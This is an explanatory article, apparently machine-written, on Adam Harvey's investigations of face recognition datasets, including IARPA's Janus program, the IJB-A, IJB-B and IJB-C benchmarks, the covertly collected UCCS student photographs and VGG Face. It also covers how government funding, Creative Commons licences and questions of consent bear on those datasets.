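# Adam Harvey on IARPA's Janus Program, the IJB Face Datasets and Government Funding of Face Recognition Research

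## Adam Harvey, face datasets and the Janus program

Researchers train face recognition software on large collections of photographs and test it on others. These collections, called face datasets, usually include a label for each person. Adam Harvey, an American technologist and artist based in Berlin, documents where the photographs come from, who pays for the datasets and who uses them. Many of the datasets come from universities, and some were funded by US intelligence and military agencies. The clearest case is Janus, a research program that ran from 2014 to 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Janus produced three public face datasets, IJB-A, IJB-B and IJB-C.

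### Harvey's projects and his thesis

Harvey both builds and criticizes computer vision systems. In 2010 he developed CV Dazzle, a camouflage technique that defeated a computer vision algorithm, for his master's thesis at New York University. In 2017 he founded VFRAME, a software toolkit for human rights investigators, and showed the first version of MegaPixels at the Glass Room, an exhibition in London. The installation compared visitors' faces with MegaFace, a dataset of about 672,000 people drawn from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

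Harvey and Jules LaPlace then developed *MegaPixels* into a website, where they promised a review of each dataset's "images, intent, and funding sources". By 2019 Harvey had gathered more than 300 face datasets and identified some 5,000 academic papers that cite them, according to the Financial Times' *Who's using your face?*, whose reporters worked with him. He had also spotted the face of Jillian York, a digital rights activist, in IJB-C. That August, in a talk also titled *MegaPixels* for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, Harvey (2019) reported that a US government agency had created and distributed a face dataset that used the club's own videos.

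The successor project, Exposing.ai, went online on 31 January 2021. Harvey (2021) built its search engine during research fellowships in Karlsruhe and Berlin, and launched it with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group. Flickr users can search for their photographs in certain face datasets. At launch the search covered six datasets, according to KIM, the Karlsruhe research group that hosted him. The search works only for datasets that were publicly accessible, contained Flickr images and kept the metadata, so a photograph it doesn't find may still be in another dataset.

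Harvey (2021) makes his general argument most fully in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, an essay he wrote in 2020. He treats a dataset as "a biometric commodity in a global information supply chain" and investigates where it came from, who financed it and who went on to use it. He doesn't judge it by what its makers intended, because other people edit, relabel and merge datasets after release, and the original purpose soon stops describing what a dataset does.

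This argument is about effects and leaves open how much blame the makers deserve. Harvey writes that researchers at Duke University "unknowingly" kept supplying a surveillance video dataset to anyone who wanted it while Chinese surveillance companies were using it. He grants that some public datasets may serve the public interest and that many contain no faces, but he objects to researchers collecting biometric data without consent and then releasing it without control. In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, a study for the Munich Security Conference, Harvey counted over 24 million such photographs in 30 public datasets, including more than 15 million from internet search engines and over 5.8 million from Flickr.

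### How software compares faces

A modern face recognition system converts each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) described the version they built at Google. A detector first finds the face and crops the image tightly around it. A neural network then turns the crop into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in an abstract space. Photographs of the same person should land close together, and photographs of different people far apart.

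The network learns to do this from examples in threes: an anchor photograph *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. If *f* stands for the conversion into coordinates, training pushes the network towards

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The squared distance between two photographs of one person must be smaller than the squared distance from one of them to a photograph of a stranger, by at least a margin α (0.2 in FaceNet). The method needs several photographs of each of many people, which is why labelled faces became so valuable.

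Once the network has learned, one-to-one verification is simple. To check whether two photographs show the same person, the operator picks a threshold distance *d*, and the software accepts any pair within it. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one unknown face with a gallery of known people and returns the nearest.

Two rates describe the errors in verification:

- True accept rate = same-person pairs within distance *d* ÷ all same-person pairs
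- False accept rate = different-person pairs within distance *d* ÷ all different-person pairs

Loosening the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. A false accept can have serious consequences when police act on it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition error.

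A network learns from the images in its training set. Researchers measure and compare finished systems on a benchmark, which is a set of images with fixed test rules. A fair test requires faces that the system has not already learned. Harvey's essay has "training datasets" in its title but also covers benchmarks. Photographs in both kinds of dataset shape the software, directly in a training set and indirectly in a benchmark, by helping researchers decide which methods to keep.

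### Why researchers turned to images from the web

Early face datasets came mostly from small teams who photographed volunteers under controlled conditions. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), published in 2007 by a group led from the University of Massachusetts, changed that practice. Researchers use "in the wild" to describe images that were not made for face recognition. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues collected LFW's 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people from online news articles. Their paper, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, gives two reasons for not staging varied photographs: it would take enormous labor, and nobody knew the right mixture of features such as sunglasses, beards and smiles. Existing photographs would supply a natural mixture, though a biased one.

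The move to web images made face datasets more realistic, but *About Face* (2021), a survey of face recognition datasets, links it to a loss of control: researchers could no longer obtain consent, record who was in the data or keep image quality consistent.

*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW) also illustrates Harvey's point about stated purposes. On its home page, Huang and colleagues warn that they published the dataset to help research on verification, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They also added results from commercial systems, including those of the Chinese companies Face++ and Baidu, according to the page's change log. Their purpose appears to have been sincere, but it did not determine how companies used their work.

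Companies then pulled ahead of academic researchers. Schroff and colleagues at Google trained FaceNet on between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people, and reached 99.63% accuracy on LFW. Facebook had used about 500 million images of more than 10 million people. Neither company released its data. In *UMDFaces*, Bansal, Nanduri and colleagues (2016) complained that this left academics "at a disadvantage". They ran a list of names through four search engines, downloaded the results and paid online workers to remove wrong faces, which produced a public training set of 367,888 faces of 8,277 people. They trained a network on this set and used IJB-A as the benchmark to test it.

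Harvey gives much the same history, in which companies and government agencies denied researchers access to the large collections, so researchers turned to the web. His agreement lends less support to Bansal and colleagues' account than it appears to, because he takes the Google and Facebook figures from their paper. Bansal and colleagues worked at the University of Maryland, a Janus contractor, and wrote under an IARPA contract. The figures are reasonably accurate, though Harvey gives "over 200 million" for Google, whose own paper gives 200 million as the top of a range.

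LFW appeared years before Google and Facebook published their results, so competition with those private collections cannot explain why researchers first turned to web images. They did so for realism, and the later race for scale reinforced the practice. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that nobody had sought informed consent from the people pictured in any of the notable training sets of the preceding six years.

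### What Janus set out to do

IARPA adopted the phrase "in the wild" for a planned program named Janus, after the two-faced Roman god. On 13 June 2013 it invited companies and universities to a briefing on the program. In *Janus Proposers' Day*, Burge (2013), the program's manager, explained that existing software worked best on what he called well-posed, frontal photographs, such as mugshots. It could fail badly when a person had aged, turned away, stood in poor light or changed expression. IARPA wanted software that could recognize faces in "media in the wild". *Intelligence researchers seek to make big improvements in biometric facial recognition* (2013), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, described this as footage from security cameras, phones, news video and other sources.

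The technical idea behind Janus was to combine every available photograph and video of a person into a single representation. Software of the time searched a video for its best frame and matched that frame against a gallery of mugshots, which threw away most of the information. Under Janus, later images could improve the representation, and an incomplete set would still produce a usable one. Burge asked that the representation stay the same size however many images went into it, and that search time grow only logarithmically with the number of people on file.

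The intended user was an intelligence analyst. Burge wanted the software to return candidates, help the analyst understand why it had chosen them, and leave the decision to the analyst. His example was the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier, and his slide quoted the city's police commissioner on the plan to "go through every frame of every video". The example made sense because face recognition software had not solved that case. Nextgov reported in *Intel Research Arm Wants to Tap 'Media in the Wild'* (2013) that "human eyeballs" had helped identify the bombers. The slide is good evidence of the kind of work IARPA had in mind, but not that any agency later used Janus software in such an investigation.

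Burge divided the program into three phases over four years, with harder material and stricter targets in each.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| People to recognize | 500+ | 2,000+ | 10,000+ |
| Video and photographs | Tens of hours | Hundreds of hours | Thousands of hours |
| True accept rate | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False accept rate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
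| Search: correct person found in 95% of cases | Within top 10 | Within top 10 | Within top 20 |

The true accept rate stays at 0.85 throughout, so a system could miss 15 of every 100 same-person pairs and still pass. Only the limit on false accepts gets stricter, and rough arithmetic shows why. A system that compares one face with 10,000 strangers at a false accept rate of 0.01 will wrongly match about 100 of them. At 0.0001, it will wrongly match about one, which an analyst can check by hand. This is only an illustration, because the makers of LFW warn that one-to-one test results are a poor guide to one-to-many search.

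These figures were plans, and the briefing carried a notice that the formal call for proposals, IARPA's *Janus Program Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2013), would supersede it. IARPA amended the call that December to correct, among other things, a note to its table of targets. The amendment also listed Noblis, a government contractor that later compiled the IJB datasets, among the outside firms that would advise IARPA on the proposals.

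IARPA's program page, *Janus*, lists the four prime contractors that led the research teams: SRI International, Systems & Technology Research, the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California. Half were universities, and the list probably understates academic involvement, because IARPA strongly encouraged bidders to form teams and the page leaves out subcontractors.

Burge encouraged the teams to publish their research in professional journals and counted publication among the required deliverables. But the teams had to send IARPA a copy of each paper at least two weeks before submitting it, and according to another slide, the program manager had to approve any public release. The teams also had to give the government complete working software at the end of each phase, while the public would get only the papers.

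This arrangement sets Janus apart from most of the datasets Harvey studies. His argument about LFW depends on a gap between what its makers intended and what happened later, and that gap is much smaller for Janus. Its managers openly described applied research for the intelligence agencies, and IARPA described its mission as pursuing an "overwhelming intelligence advantage over our future adversaries". Harvey asks whether the people in the photographs ever agreed to help, a question that applies even if one fully accepts IARPA's account.

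The program used their photographs in its tests. IARPA promised to supply the teams with images and video, and a government-led group would score the results independently. Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, observed that accuracy on the existing public benchmarks had reached its ceiling, and that most of them contained only faces that an ordinary face detector could already find. IJB-A, which replaced those benchmarks, covered 500 people, the number that Burge had set for the first phase.

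## What the Janus benchmark files contain and how they were collected

Noblis built IJB-A from a list of names. Klare and colleagues explain that its staff chose each person by hand and tried to include people from around the world. The staff searched the internet for photographs and videos of each person, such as Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister. They looked for files under a Creative Commons licence, a public copyright licence that lets others reuse a work on stated conditions. They entered the web addresses in a spreadsheet, with the times when the person appeared in each video, and a program downloaded the files at the end of each day.

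Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then labelled the images in three steps:

1. They drew a box around every face in each image or video frame. At least five workers handled each image, and Noblis merged their boxes.
2. They looked at a clear reference picture of the named person and picked the box that held that person's face.
3. They marked the centre of each visible eye and the base of the nose.

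An analyst inspected the results for all 500 people and corrected errors. The whole process took 1,501,267 annotations.

Drawing the face boxes by hand let Noblis keep faces in profile or half hidden, which the automatic detectors used for earlier datasets tended to miss. It also added bystanders to the dataset. Workers boxed 13,741 faces in IJB-A's 5,712 still images, so more than half of those faces presumably belonged to people Noblis never named. Bystanders are not in the list of names and have little chance of finding out that the dataset includes them.

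Noblis automated the choice of people for IJB-B. *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* (Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues, 2017) describes the process. The team took 10,000 names, 500 women and 500 men from each of ten regions, from Freebase, a collaborative online database. They ranked these candidates by the number of Creative Commons videos of them on YouTube, then searched Google and Yahoo for up to 20 Creative Commons images of each person. If Mechanical Turk workers recognized the person in at least two of the images, the team downloaded all of that person's Creative Commons videos from YouTube.

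This ranking probably greatly affected who ended up in the dataset. Someone with many freely licensed videos ranked above a more famous person with few, which favoured politicians, conference speakers and anyone else whose hosts or fans publish under Creative Commons.

The search found 1,500 new people. To keep the test fair, Whitelam and colleagues dropped 106 who also appeared in VGG Face or CASIA WebFace, two public training sets. They dropped another 49 because of wrong or ambiguous labels, then added the remaining 1,345 to the 500 from IJB-A.

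### What is in the files

The three datasets grew quickly. The number of pairs in IJB-B comes from the paper by Whitelam and colleagues. The other figures for IJB-B and IJB-C come from the NIST guides supplied with the files, *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* (2017) and *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (2017).

| | IJB-A | IJB-B | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named people | 500 | 1,845 | 3,531 |
| Still images with faces | 5,712 | 11,754 | 21,294 |
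| Videos | 2,085 | 7,011 | 11,779 |
| Different-person pairs in the main verification test | 10,000 in each of ten rounds | 8,000,000 | 15,638,932 |

Whitelam and colleagues also give a total of 21,798 stills for IJB-B, which includes 10,044 pictures without faces, used to test whether software reports faces where there are none. IJB-C has a similar collection, but its total of 21,294 leaves it out, so IJB-B has fewer stills with faces despite its higher total.

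Each face comes with labels from Mechanical Turk workers for sex, age group, facial hair, whether something covered part of the face, and skin tone on a six-step scale from "Light Pink" to "Dark Brown". Klare and colleagues used these labels to make the IJB-A test harder. They compared different people only if they had the same recorded sex and their skin tones were no more than one step apart, so software could not score well just by telling men from women.

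Klare and colleagues claimed that their dataset had the widest geographic spread of any public face dataset, but the others had little spread. Of their 500 subjects, 284 came from Europe or North America, 41 from Africa and 29 from the Middle East. Whitelam and colleagues described IJB-B as more even, though "still biased towards subjects from North America and India".

### Why the makers wanted larger datasets

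IARPA's accuracy targets explain much of the growth. Its plan for the last phase of Janus asked for a true accept rate of 0.85 at a false accept rate of 0.0001. The main verification test in IJB-C has 19,557 same-person pairs and 15,638,932 different-person pairs, so a system that exactly met the target would produce:

- 0.85 × 19,557 ≈ 16,600 correct matches
- 0.0001 × 15,638,932 ≈ 1,560 false matches

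It would also miss about 2,900 same-person pairs. Roughly one in twelve of the matches it reported would be wrong despite the low false accept rate, because different-person pairs outnumber same-person pairs by about 800 to 1.

IJB-A was too small to test this target. Each round had only 10,000 different-person pairs, so the same system would make one false match on average. It might make none or three by chance, so a tester could not distinguish it from a system with twice the error rate. With 1,560 expected false matches, chance would shift the count by only about 40 either way if the pairs were independent. They aren't fully independent, since the same people recur in many pairs, but the measured error rate is still far more stable.

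Adding people quickly increases the number of possible pairs, because *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. The 167 people in each IJB-A test round can form 13,861 pairs, while the 3,531 in IJB-C can form over 6.2 million. The IJB-C test has even more pairs than that because it uses several sets of images for each person. Whitelam and colleagues justified a larger dataset by saying that IJB-A had too few different-person comparisons to measure false accept rates of 0.0001 and below, which they called "operationally relevant".

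IJB-A was hard even at looser settings. Klare and colleagues reported that, at a false accept rate of 0.01, software the government already owned recognized only 40.6% of same-person pairs. By 2017, the best result Whitelam and colleagues cited was 82.2%, just short of the 85% IARPA had planned for the first phase.

### Test material for the Janus teams

IJB-C was a public benchmark, but NIST's guide to it contains instructions for "Janus performers", IARPA's term for the teams under contract. In one test the performers had to find the IJB-C subjects in a collection of photographs and video frames, which the guide compares to "the operational workflow performed in practice today". In another test the performers grouped unknown faces by person, and Noblis then searched for each group in a gallery of known people. The guide also specifies the software commands, such as "janus_search", and the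 layout of the result files.

The contractors also helped correct the data. The guide lists changes under "STR Feedback" and "UMD Feedback", initials that match two of the program's four prime contractors, Systems & Technology Research and the University of Maryland. STR's feedback led Noblis to merge two entries for Queen Máxima of the Netherlands. After UMD's feedback, Noblis removed several "chimeric" subjects, presumably entries that mixed more than one person's face. Two of them were the Polish politicians Lech and Jarosław Kaczyński, who were identical twins.

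Noblis made further corrections of its own, removing ten video frames wrongly labelled as Tony Blair and four wrongly labelled as Vladimir Putin. It also merged the entry for the Nigerian musician Femi Kuti into that of his father, Fela Kuti, which introduced an error unless the pictures under Femi's name showed Fela. Such mistakes matter in a test that counts rare false matches, because software loses points for correctly recognizing a mislabelled face.

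This evidence closely links the people in IJB-C to the intelligence program. The contractors' own tests used their images, and the public received most of the same material, though Noblis withdrew one test from a draft version and kept it for internal evaluation.

### What Harvey found in IJB-C

*IARPA Janus Benchmark C*, a page on Exposing.ai (Harvey and LaPlace, 2021), traces 5,757 of the photographs to their originals on Flickr. That is about 27% of the stills with faces. The site's search engine won't find people who appear in IJB-C only through YouTube videos or other websites.

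Harvey and LaPlace report 11,799 videos, but NIST's guide lists 11,779. This looks like a minor copying error. A later table in Harvey's *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (2022) is less reliable. It gives 11,799 as the number of images and Flickr as their source, which contradicts both NIST's guide and his earlier page.

The download includes a file with the full names of all 3,531 people. Among them, Harvey and LaPlace found the artist Ai Weiwei, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, the journalist Jeremy Scahill and Jill Magid, an artist whose work deals with surveillance. The Financial Times identified three board members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and at least three Middle Eastern political activists, including an Egyptian scientist who joined the 2011 Tahrir Square protests. None of the people the newspaper described had known they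 were in the dataset.

These examples show that IJB-C includes critics of surveillance, but not how many. Harvey and LaPlace picked a dozen names to publish and did not count the rest by occupation. Their list of the YouTube channels that supplied the most videos suggests that the dataset focuses mainly on other people. M5sParlamento, the channel of an Italian political party's members of parliament, supplied the most, with 175 videos. The World Economic Forum supplied 116, and many of the other large sources are channels for Bollywood fans.

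The examples also don't suggest that Noblis sought out its critics. Harvey and LaPlace write that the reasons for choosing these people are unclear. If Noblis followed the procedure for IJB-B, a plausible reason is that digital rights campaigners often speak at conferences whose hosts tend to favour open licences, so they would rank high on a list sorted by number of free videos.

In February 2019, Harvey texted Jillian York, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in Berlin, about the dataset. According to the Financial Times, the dataset held nearly a dozen images of her from 2008 to 2015. About half a dozen were stills from YouTube videos of her talks, and two were pictures a photographer friend had taken at closed meetings, where she was "goofing around with friends".

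Harvey and LaPlace give a different count, reporting 41 frames of York from a single video, her 2015 lecture "Sin in the Time of Technology" at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress. Neither source explains the difference. The newspaper may have counted a run of similar frames as one image. The figure of 41 is plausible, since IJB-C contains about 33 video frames per person on average.

York told the Financial Times she was troubled that "someone was watching videos of me and clipping stills". That was probably close to the truth, because Mechanical Turk workers watched each IJB-B video to confirm that it showed the right person and to mark when that person appeared, and software then extracted the frames. York objected most to the purpose: "It's not that my image is being used, it's about how it's being used." The newspaper also wrote that her face had helped to build systems that the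 federal government uses. IJB-C's contents can't establish that, because they are only what researchers had available for testing.

### Whether a copyright licence amounts to consent

The makers thought they had solved the legal problem of redistributing the images. Klare and colleagues listed "clear authority for re-distribution" among IJB-A's advantages, and Whitelam and colleagues criticized earlier datasets for lacking it in slides for a July 2017 talk. The makers also took licences more seriously than some other researchers did. IJB-C comes with files that record the licence and the credit due for its images and videos. In COCO, a well-known collection of everyday photographs, Harvey found more than 57,000 Creative Commons pictures of people. Nearly all of them required credit, but COCO included no credit for any of them.

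The official notices were more cautious than the papers. NIST's guide to IJB-B warns that the government relied on the "stated and represented due diligence of contractors" and did not guarantee that the images infringed no one's rights. It invites owners whose work carries a different licence to write in, but doesn't invite people who only appear in the pictures to do so.

Harvey's main objection is to that omission. The copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants a Creative Commons licence, so York's friend could license the two photographs without asking her. The Creative Commons organization agrees with him on this point. It published *Use and Fair Use* in March 2019, after NBC News reported that IBM had assembled a face dataset from a million Flickr photographs. Its chief executive, Ryan Merkley, wrote that the licences ease copyright restrictions but that "copyright is not a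 good tool to protect individual privacy". In a later post, Creative Commons added that a licence to reuse a photo does not include permission to use the likenesses of the people in it.

The Financial Times quotes the makers as choosing "subjects with diverse occupations" because a set made up only of celebrities may represent the world's population less well. This is a sound argument for a fairer test, but it makes consent a harder question. An actor or a head of state expects strangers to copy and study their picture, but a campaigner who gave a few talks has much less reason to. The legal notice in IJB-C calls its subjects "celebrities and Internet personalities", which is a poor description of such people.

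One of Harvey's weaker arguments is that anyone using a Creative Commons face photograph must break either the licence, which requires a name, or biometric privacy law, which restricts linking names to faces. But the licence requires credit for the creator, who is usually not the person in the picture. Noblis could have credited every photographer and still left out the list of subjects' names.

Harvey and LaPlace also call the use of YouTube videos a "clear violation" of the site's policy. They cite two memos in which Google said that YouTube's terms forbid using its data for face recognition. Google issued the memos in November 2020 and May 2021, but IJB-C dates from 2017. The memos may have clarified an existing rule, as Harvey and LaPlace believe, but they are not enough to establish what the terms prohibited when Noblis downloaded the videos. They do show that a free copyright licence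 on a video doesn't resolve every question about downloading it.

Others see nothing wrong with the practice. The Center for Data Innovation's *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019) defended IBM, arguing that it could lawfully distribute Creative Commons images. The think tank added that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, also allowed companies to collect and use pictures that had no open licence. If that is right, choosing a stricter licence does little to stop a company from training software privately.

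Harvey nevertheless advises people to stop using Creative Commons for images of people, at least until the organization makes "drastic changes". HOLO's *Creative Commons Licenses Feed Biometric Datasets, Adam Harvey Warns* (2023) quotes him acknowledging that ordinary copyright doesn't protect against biometric use either, but it does prohibit others from redistributing the file, which Creative Commons permits. The Janus papers support his argument, since the researchers valued the licences because they allowed redistribution. Avoiding Creative Commons would still give only partial protection. Labeled Faces in the Wild consisted of news photographs, and its makers distributed it widely without relying on Creative Commons.

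Open Future's *AI Commons* faults Creative Commons for shifting responsibility to other bodies in its 2019 statement. Open Future is not neutral, because Harvey wrote his 2022 report for its project, but the complaint is fair. Creative Commons told people what its licences could not do, but gave those in the pictures no new way to object. Harvey would prefer regulation of biometric data.

### NIST stops distributing the datasets

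On 14 March 2023 NIST stopped distributing IJB-A, IJB-B and IJB-C. It gave no reason in its notice and did not mention privacy, licensing or Harvey. The timing does not suggest that he prompted the decision either, since Exposing.ai had been online for more than two years, the Financial Times had published York's story in 2019, and Janus had ended in 2020.

NIST had other ways to measure face recognition. On the same page, it recommends its Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which developers submit their software and the images never leave the agency. It also admits that its first challenge, built on IJB-A, was a poor way to follow progress because most groups that used the dataset never submitted results. In-house testing avoids the uncontrolled release that Harvey objects to, but it doesn't mean that the people in the images agreed to take part.

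The withdrawal ended the official supply but did not remove the copies that researchers already had. *IJB-C Dataset*, an undated page from the Swiss research institute Idiap, explains how to run the IJB-C tests with Idiap's software, but users must already have the original files.

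## What funding acknowledgements show about academic face datasets

IARPA put its name on the Janus benchmarks, but for most university datasets the only public trace of government money is a sentence or two at the end of a research paper thanking the funders, often with a contract number. Harvey uses these acknowledgements to link university datasets to intelligence and military agencies.

*Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) is a typical example. The researchers used photographs of people crossing the campus of the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS). They credit part of their funding to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, and part to IARPA, under contract 2014-14071600012.

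This is good evidence that IARPA's money went to the authors' work, since they report it themselves. But "part" could mean a tenth of the cost or nearly all of it, and they don't say which tasks the money paid for. The acknowledgement also doesn't show that IARPA ordered the dataset, received a copy or used it. Günther and colleagues add that the government may distribute reprints of the paper for its own purposes, but this permission doesn't extend to the photographs.

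### The students photographed at Colorado Springs

Terrance Boult, a computer science professor, led the project that produced the UnConstrained College Students dataset. According to Harvey's *UnConstrained College Students Dataset* (2021), the team pointed an 18-megapixel camera with an 800mm telephoto lens out of an office window at a path about 150 metres away. They programmed it to take pictures between classes, when most people would pass. The dataset has 16,149 photographs of more than 1,700 people.

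Günther and colleagues state that these people were unaware of the collection, which took place on 20 days between February 2012 and September 2013. Many were looking at their phones or talking to friends. The team cropped more than 70,000 faces by hand but could match only about half of them to a particular person. Timetables helped with the matching, and UCCS notes on its page about the first release that a student with a 12:30 class on Mondays and Wednesdays would appear on almost all of those days.

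Boult gave his fullest defence to a campus newspaper. He said that people's faces change slightly when they know someone is photographing them, so asking permission would have defeated the purpose (Schmidt, 2019, *UCCS research for facial recognition proved technology not ready*). According to the same article, the University of Maryland did similar research with its subjects' permission.

That alternative produced a much smaller dataset. *Datasets for Face Recognition at a Distance (FRAD)* (Klare, 2015) lists a Maryland dataset, probably the same one, with 17 cooperating people, and Boult's first release, with 308 people. Klare, who also led the paper on IJB-A, called Boult's "the most covert dataset available to date". He meant that it was useful, since he argued that test data should match the conditions in which an agency will use the software.

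### Which agency paid for which stage

Harvey names three main sources of government money:

- IARPA
- the Office of Naval Research, through a Defense Department scheme for university teams known as ONR MURI
- the Special Operations Command, through a scheme that funds research by small businesses

He draws this list from two papers. Archana Sapkota and Boult published the first in 2013, with the first release of the dataset, and Günther and colleagues published the second in 2017. Since the 2017 paper credits only the NSF and IARPA, the Navy and Special Operations money presumably paid for the earlier work.

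The dates rule out Janus as the origin of the photographs. IARPA announced the program in June 2013, more than a year after the camera began taking pictures, and Security Magazine reported from IARPA's documents that the program would begin in April 2014. Harvey's table gives dates for 10,917 of the photographs, the latest being 26 February 2013.

IARPA's money could still have paid for later work on them. Günther and colleagues greatly extended the first release and used it for a competition. Boult told Schmidt that by the end of 2016 his group had a separate, broader IARPA project that included measuring how far the software had advanced in four years.

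In his 2020 essay, Harvey doesn't separate these stages. He cites the university's part in Janus as "establishing" that the dataset was created in the interest of defence and intelligence agencies. But the photographs were taken before Janus existed, so the university's part in the program can't establish that they were taken for those agencies.

Boult's account supports the military half of the claim much better. He told Schmidt that the Navy funded the project to find a way to detect human threats to its ports, bases and ships, and that it bought his analysis in 2013. The Navy therefore had a practical use in mind from the start, which an acknowledgement alone would not have shown.

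The evidence about the Special Operations Command is thinner. Thalen's *College students unknowingly photographed as part of secret face recognition project* also lists it as a funder but doesn't explain what it paid for. Boult's account to Schmidt mentions only the Navy and IARPA.

### Boult's replies

In June 2019 Boult told Harvey by email that his team "did not provide data to any government agency when they collected it". He added that no US agency appeared to have downloaded the data for the competition and that the funding was meant to assess the state of the art.

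He was in a good position to know about the competition. According to Schmidt, researchers needed approval to receive the dataset, the organizers did not allow anonymous entries, and only about seven to ten groups took part. His denial doesn't clearly cover the first release, which UCCS offered to US institutions under tight restrictions, but there is no evidence that an agency obtained it.

Harvey replies that progress in face recognition depends partly on data, so the agencies could benefit without receiving any photographs. Boult said something similar in a May 2019 story on iNFOnews.ca, explaining that the study was "trying to make facial recognition better", especially at long range. The same story reports that his team first tested whether software met the Navy's standards, found that it didn't, and then tried to improve it. "Assessing the state of the art" therefore describes only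 the first step of the project.

Boult told Schmidt that the best software reached about 30% accuracy in 2013 and about 55% in the later competitions. He said he had warned the government that the software was not ready.

The 2017 results support him. The software had to identify people it had reference photographs of and ignore everyone else. The entry with the most correct identifications recognized almost 90% of the 12,636 known faces, but it also made more than 30,000 false identifications. Günther and colleagues judged this "far too high to be usable in a real scenario". When the test photographs were taken on a different day from the reference photographs, no entry could identify 20% of the known faces without making more than 1,000 false identifications. A funder can still use such results to avoid buying software that doesn't work.

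Boult also argued that better software would protect the public. Thalen quotes him as saying it is "not good" if police use a system that matches the wrong person. Fewer false matches would be a real benefit, but that doesn't explain why these students should have supplied the data without being asked for permission. David Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accused the project of "essentially normalizing Peeping Tom culture".

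### Ethics approval and removal

The university's ethics board approved the research. Boult told Schmidt that the board saw "very little risk", because the camera covered a public place and the team was not identifying anyone by name. A university spokesman went further, saying the study had collected no personal information. That claim is hard to reconcile with the main risk Schmidt describes, that somebody might recognize a face in the dataset and learn where that person was. The approval shows that Boult followed the university's procedure, but it does not replace the students' consent.

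To reduce the risk, the team delayed the release until most of the students would have graduated. Accounts of the delay conflict. The university said it was five years, while Schmidt's article gives four years from the end of the study in 2013. But iNFOnews.ca reports that the dataset went online in 2016, at most about three years after the last photographs. The smaller first release seems to have circulated even sooner, since Klare described it as available in 2015, when some of the students in it could still have been on campus.

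The dataset was offline by 15 April 2019. Harvey says UCCS suspended it after he published his report and metadata from the image files, such as the time of each photograph, and that it did so in response. Boult told Schmidt that his team had taken it down to clean it again, because location data left in the files threatened privacy and allowed competitors to cheat. The two explanations are compatible, since both concern information the team should have removed before release.

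Boult offered to delete the pictures of anyone who came forward. According to Thalen, Boult said former students would have to "come and sit in my lab" and look through thousands of photographs. He said he couldn't search for them himself because the images were too poor for him to recognize each person. The withdrawal was temporary, as the University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge* later used the same dataset for another competition.

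### VGG Face and its IARPA contract

Omkar Parkhi, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman at the University of Oxford released VGG Face in 2015. Harvey's *VGG Face* (2021) describes a dataset of 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, mostly celebrities. The researchers took 5,000 popular names from the Internet Movie Database and downloaded 200 pictures of each person from Google Image Search. Human annotators then decided which people had enough usable pictures.

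Harvey found no sign that the researchers had asked anyone's permission. The dataset includes the comedian John Oliver, who later criticized face recognition on his television show. The licence is also confusing, because it says that Oxford supplies only web addresses since the pictures are under copyright, but then places those pictures under a Creative Commons licence. Harvey traced one picture of Oliver to a stock photo agency.

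The Oxford researchers credited IARPA contract 2014-14071600010. Harvey doesn't call this a Janus contract, and IARPA doesn't list Oxford among the program's four prime contractors. But it probably was one, for several reasons:

- The number begins with 2014, the year Janus started, and differs only in its last digit from the contract that Günther and colleagues cite. Harvey notes that their university's website describes its work on Janus.
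- In a 2016 survey of results on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), Huang and colleagues credit the very same contract as the Oxford team. Most of them worked at American universities, so the contract probably covered a consortium.
- Janus did pay European universities that are missing from IARPA's list. MICC's *GLAIVE/JANUS Unconstrained face recognition* describes one such project at the University of Florence, in collaboration with the Information Sciences Institute, part of the University of Southern California.

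If the contract was part of Janus, IARPA was doing more than supporting science in general when it funded the Oxford research, because it expected working software from its Janus teams. That still wouldn't show that IARPA asked for this dataset.

### Whether academics needed the data

The Oxford researchers justified VGG Face by pointing to the far larger private collections at Google and Facebook, much as Bansal and colleagues later did for UMDFaces. Harvey answers that IARPA and its parent office, which funded the work, are not academic organizations. He also objects that the researchers treated celebrities' faces as "a free and public commodity".

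VGG Face had at most 2.6% as many images as Google had used to train FaceNet, but it had far more of each person, about 990 on average compared with Google's 12 to 25. This gave academics many examples of how one person's face can vary, but from far fewer people.

Harvey's point about the funders shows that this argument is incomplete, but doesn't refute it, because academics lacked data no matter who paid for their research. An intelligence agency had its own reasons to want better face recognition, and a public dataset served both it and the academics. For example, the Colorado team's entry in the 2017 competition relied on the publicly available VGG Face network, so research that IARPA funded at Oxford helped research it funded in Colorado.

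The comparison with Google and Facebook also leaves the question of consent open. It explains why researchers wanted the pictures, but the people in them had no part in the rivalry and gained no say over the result.

### The claim about CIA and NSA funding

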